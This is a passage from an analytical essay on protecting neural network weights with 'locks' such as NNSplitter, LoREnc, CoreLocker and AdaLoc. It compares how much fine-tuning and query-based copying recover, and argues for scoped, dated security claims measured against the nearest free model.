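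While testing NNSplitter, Zhou and colleagues tried putting all the wrong weights into a network's first layer instead of spreading them over many layers. Both versions drastically reduced accuracy, but the first-layer version offered no lasting protection against fine-tuning on 10% of the training data. The two locks would have scored about the same on a test of output quality alone.

### What fine-tuning restores

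Ahn and colleagues locked Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, once with NNSplitter and once with their own LoREnc. They then fine-tuned each locked model for one epoch (one pass through the training samples). The table gives the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. The original model scored 0.267.

| Attacker's training samples | NNSplitter | LoREnc |
|---|---|---|
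| None | 0.187 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.251 | 0.231 |

Training on 1,000 samples restored the NNSplitter model to its original score. The program processed 32 samples at a time, so this took only about 31 weight updates.

LoREnc held up much better, but 100,000 samples still raised its score by 0.113, about 76% of the 0.149 it had lost. Ahn and colleagues' conclusion that LoREnc consistently prevents meaningful recovery therefore seems too strong. Recovering 76% of the lost score doesn't necessarily mean recovering 76% of the lost usefulness, so the pictures may still have been poor. But the score was still rising at the largest amount of data they tried, and captioned images are easy to collect online.

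The experiment also can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training, since each sample was used only once. The model received about 31 updates with 1,000 samples and about 3,100 with 100,000. A real attacker with 1,000 samples could train on them a hundred times, and might do better than 0.159.

Ahn and colleagues also varied how many of the strongest pieces LoREnc removes from each weight matrix:

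| Pieces removed | Score when locked | Score after 100,000 samples | Share of the loss recovered | Extra running time on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.249 | 87% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.231 | 76% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.127 | 0.220 | 66% | 19% |
| 64 | 0.132 | 0.187 | 41% | 28% |

The locked scores are almost the same in every row, so an owner who looked only at those would see no reason to remove more than one piece. But removing 64 pieces instead of one cuts the attacker's recovery through fine-tuning by more than half, though it also makes the model slower.

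The designers of other locks ran similar tests with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images:

| Lock and network | Attacker's images | Accuracy when locked | After fine-tuning | Original or authorized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter, VGG-11 | 5,000 | 10.8% | 48.8% | 92.4% |
| CoreLocker, VGG-19 | 5,000 | 10.0% | 39.5% | 93.5% |
| CoreLocker, ResNet-164 | 5,000 | 10.0% | 35.1% | 94.7% |
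| AdaLoc, ResNet-152 | Up to 10,000 | 10.0% | 26.6% | 91.3% |

These figures can't be used to rank the locks, because the networks and training methods differ. The CoreLocker results are also averages of three runs that varied a lot. For VGG-19, the average gain was 29.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 9. An attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result, so owners should report the best run as well as the average.

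### When the attack is too weak

An attacker with 10,000 labelled images could almost certainly do far better than AdaLoc's 26.6%, the strongest-looking result in the table, by fine-tuning a public network instead. Wang and colleagues, who designed AdaLoc, started from public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Full fine-tuning on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a ResNet-152 an accuracy of 94.3%, and fine-tuning the public network on only 10,000 would give a lower accuracy.

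A sensible attacker would therefore discard the locked file. That may mean AdaLoc works very well, since the stolen file would be worthless. But 26.6% is then only the result of one poor way to use the images, and the attacker could have a much better model.

An owner learns little from testing a lock against an attack that doesn't suit it. The CoreLocker paper tests pruning, which can remove weights that an owner has corrupted. Pruning restored at most about one percentage point of accuracy, and the paper describes the lock as completely robust against it. But CoreLocker removes important weights instead of corrupting them, so pruning the remaining ones was unlikely to help.

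AdaLoc allows its attacker to fine-tune or prune the model, add adapters, or train a new model on its outputs. It tests only fine-tuning and relies on the earlier analysis of CoreLocker for the rest. CoreLocker's own evaluation covered only fine-tuning and pruning, so the evidence of protection against adapters and training on outputs is weaker than the list of allowed attacks suggests.

The measure can also be wrong for the purpose. Ahn and colleagues tested LoREnc against Spectral DeTuning, which compares several fine-tuned versions of a model to estimate the weights they have in common. They judged the attack by how far its estimates were from the original weights. Yang and colleagues consider preventing weight recovery too weak a goal for practical security. An attacker's weights could be far from the originals and still produce good pictures.

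### The nearest free model

NNSplitter and CoreLocker both assume that the attacker has little training data, because someone with plenty could train a competitive model without stealing one. Even to an attacker with less data, a stolen file is worth only what it adds to what they could do without it. To measure this, the owner should compare the attacker's results with those of someone who starts from the nearest free model and has the same data and computing power.

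Suppose a private image generator scores 0.267, and an attacker can restore a locked copy to 0.231. Restoring the copy is worthwhile if the best free generator reaches only 0.20 with the same effort, but not if the free generator reaches 0.25. Ahn and colleagues' experiment can't show which case is more likely, because it uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is itself free to download, as a stand-in for a private model.

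Some researchers have made this comparison, including El Feghali and colleagues, who used invented biographies. In the Collapse experiments, surrogates built from NNSplitter's weights were on average 28 percentage points more accurate than surrogates built from the public model alone, so the attacker gained that much accuracy from having the file.

The baseline rises when developers release better free models. A lock on ordinary programming ability might become pointless within a year, because anyone could download a free model that programs just as well. A lock on unpublished facts could keep its value for much longer.

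### What queries alone can copy

Anyone who can query the unlocked model can also copy it by sending it many prompts, recording the answers, and fine-tuning a free model on them. Khan notes that attackers have approximated models behind APIs with "modest query budgets". The quality of the copy depends on how many answers the attacker collects, how well they choose the prompts, and how capable the free model already was.

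This gives the *black-box reference*, the best surrogate an attacker could build from inputs and outputs alone. A lock on the file can't push an attacker below this level, because even perfect obfuscation would let an authorized customer send inputs and read outputs. An owner who wants to reduce this kind of copying has to limit the number of queries, raise the price or watch for suspicious customers.

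Making the released model slow doesn't prevent copying either. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough computing power can train a faster model on a slow model's answers. With TaylorMLP, collecting 100,000 answers could take eight times as long as usual. But the attacker has to collect them only once, and can then use the copy at full speed.

The right baseline depends on the attacker. A thief who has never had access to the unlocked model should be compared with someone who has only the nearest free model. A paying customer, or a thief who can also buy a subscription, should be compared with someone who has the free model and the same number of answers. In either case, the value of the locked file is

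gain(B) = Q_file(B) − Q_without(B)

Here B is the attacker's budget, Q_file(B) is the quality of the best surrogate they can build with the file, and Q_without(B) is the quality of the best one they can build without it. The gain can't be negative, because an attacker can always ignore the file. A practical lock succeeds if the gain stays below a stated threshold for every budget up to B.

Experiments can only show that Q_file(B) is at least a certain value, since someone may find a better attack. The same is true of Q_without(B). If researchers try hard to improve the free model but make little effort with the locked one, the lock will look better than it is.

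### The parts of a scoped claim

Cryptographic definitions already state limits of this kind. In Yang and colleagues' game for efficient inference, a scheme is secure for a particular training dataset if no attacker with less than a stated amount of computation has more than a negligible chance of winning. A proof would cover every attack within that limit. A practical claim covers only the attacks that someone has tried, so it needs to give more detail:

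- **What the lock protects.** This could be the exact weights, a skill or a set of facts. A lock may protect one of these and not the others.
- **The attacker's position and knowledge.** The owner should say whether the attacker can send prompts, has the file or owns the device, and whether they know how the lock works.
- **The budget.** This includes training examples, queries, computing power and skill. Zhou and colleagues aim to stop attackers who make "reasonable efforts", which could mean an afternoon on a laptop or a month on a cluster.
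- **The measure and threshold.** The measure should reflect what the attacker wants, and the threshold should say how much they may gain over the baseline. A second measure can reveal knowledge that the first one misses. CoreLocker's designers checked how often the right class was among a network's top three guesses, and found that this had also fallen to chance.
- **The attacks tried.** The owner should report how many times they ran each attack, and the best result.
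- **The assumptions.** For example, a TEE may have to keep the key secret.
- **The date.** Better attacks, free models and tools can make an old claim false even though the lock hasn't changed.

### Three published claims, rewritten

Khan describes K-OTG in the abstract as a way "to prevent unauthorized use". In the limitations section, Khan claims only practical access control on a server whose software nobody can bypass, and acknowledges the small tests and the lack of red-teaming. A scoped version would be:

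In tests published in December 2025, two models with at most three billion weights gave no useful answers to small samples of ordinary prompts sent without a key. A key for another role worked on up to 10% of prompts. The tests included no deliberate attacks. The claim of protection applies to people who can only send prompts, and assumes that the server's software, keys and secret are safe. It doesn't cover stolen files or customers who train a copy on the model's answers.

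This version gives no attacker budget because Khan didn't measure one. Readers can therefore see that there is no evidence that the lock would stop someone who spends even an hour trying to get around it.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that LoREnc "mathematically guarantees structural collapse" for unauthorized users, but earlier in the paper they say that it is meant to resist known extraction methods in practice and doesn't provide formal cryptographic protection. They prove only that, for a fixed number of components of the singular value decomposition, removing the strongest ones changes the weight matrix the most, as measured by the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights.

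A large change in the weights doesn't guarantee a change in the output. Suppose the output layer of a model with a two-token vocabulary is a matrix with the rows (10, 1) and (10, −1). Its strongest piece has the rows (10, 0) and (10, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). For the hidden state (1, 1), the scores change from 11 and 9 to 1 and −1. The first score is still 2 higher, so softmax gives the same probabilities. This is true for every hidden state, even though the removed piece accounts for 99% of the matrix, measured by the squares of its entries.

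Real weight matrices are less convenient for the attacker, and LoREnc does badly damage most of the models that Ahn and colleagues tested. But the evidence for this comes from their experiments. The mathematics guarantees something different, which is that authorized users get the original output back, apart from rounding errors. A scoped version would be:

In tests published in May 2026, removing the four strongest pieces from each protected matrix cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIP score from 0.267 to 0.118. An attacker with the published files but no restoration keys could raise it to 0.159 by training for one pass through 1,000 samples, and to 0.231 with one pass through 100,000. Longer training may recover more. The claim of protection assumes that a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the keys. More compact models may need more pieces removed, since Sana still generated recognizable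 dogs and aeroplanes with four removed.

El Feghali and colleagues write that the key to a Tiered Language Model behaves "more like a cryptographic secret than a soft access control". In the limitations section, they say that their tests with partial keys "should not be interpreted as a formal guarantee", and that attackers could search for the permutation or look for clues in the model's internal values. A scoped version would be:

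In a June 2026 experiment, researchers attacked a model with 180 million weights that had memorized 400 invented biographies in its keyed arrangement. They applied random parts of the key, with 100 trials for each fraction, and the model recalled almost none of the facts until they used more than 90% of the key. They didn't test attackers who use a partial key to search for the rest. The result concerns only isolated facts, so it doesn't show that the lock would protect a skill.

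All three papers include caveats, but the abstract of Khan's paper and the conclusion of Ahn and colleagues' paper leave them out. A scoped claim includes its limits, which matters when an owner relies on the claim to decide whether to release a model.

### What a broken lock can be worth

Whether a practical lock is worth having depends on what the owner loses when it fails. The numbers in the following example are invented.

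A company sells a locked model to 1,000 businesses for $5,000 a year each, and replaces it after 12 months. Breaking the lock takes a specialist six weeks and costs $40,000, including computing. No business would spend that much to save $5,000. But someone could break the lock once and sell copies for $500 each. With 200 buyers, they would take in $100,000, which is $60,000 more than they spent breaking the lock.

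Suppose a pirated copy appears nine months into the year, and 200 customers then stop paying. The company loses their fees for the last three months, or $250,000. Without the lock, the copy would have appeared on the first day and cost the company $1 million over the year. The lock saved $750,000 even though someone broke it, so the company might reasonably buy it again for the next model.

Now suppose the locked part of the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The nine months still have some value, but the harm doesn't end when the company replaces the model, because the company can't recall the old file, which remains just as dangerous. One person who breaks the lock can also share the result with others.

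The number of attackers also matters more. If 500 people try to break the lock and each has a 1% chance, then on average five succeed. A seller who loses five customers out of 500 has lost 1% of its income from them. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because everyone is attacking the same lock and may fail for the same reason. This makes the chance of at least one success lower than 99.3%, but it could still be far higher than each attacker's 1% chance.

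### False assurance or useful delay

Critics can fairly object that an unproved lock gives false assurance. Yang and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning often removed safeguards supported only by tests. An owner who trusts a weak lock might publish a model they would otherwise have kept on a server. If the lock fails, the owner would have been better off with no lock.

A lock can be useful even if it eventually fails. It makes an attack harder and more expensive, which stops people who lack the determination or the money, and it delays the rest. If a model can find weaknesses in software, a nine-month delay could give companies time to fix them, as long as they know about the danger and use the time.

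Both arguments can be right, because they assume different alternatives. An owner who will publish the model anyway usually has little to lose by adding a lock, apart from the cost and any loss of quality. If the owner would otherwise keep the model on a server, the alternative is no release, so the lock needs to withstand every attacker for as long as the capability is dangerous. None of the fine-tuning results above comes close to showing that a lock can do this.

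The charge of false assurance is therefore most serious for the use El Feghali and colleagues propose, in which an owner publishes a model with advanced virology knowledge locked inside it. Delay isn't a good enough reason to include that knowledge when the owner could leave it out. The charge is much weaker for a company that sells an image generator, because the company can estimate its losses and customers who use a pirated copy risk legal trouble.

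### Why budgets based on expertise age quickly

In the invented example, the specialist's six weeks protected the company only because specialists are scarce and expensive. AI systems that can write and test code may make this expertise much easier to get.

To break a lock, an attacker has to read about how it works, write code to probe it and learn from failed attempts. If an AI system can do most of this, a lock that once took a specialist six weeks to break might take a few days of computing. Restrictions on the most capable systems may delay this, but an owner who publishes a file has to think about the tools that attackers will have years later.

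Budgets for computing power and data last somewhat longer. An owner should state computing power as a number of operations, because the price of computing changes. Unpublished facts can remain scarce, but an attacker who needs ordinary examples of programming or mathematics can ask another model to write them. Skill is the hardest part to measure and will probably become easy to obtain soonest. The safest practical claim therefore follows Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes that the attacker has all the skill they need.
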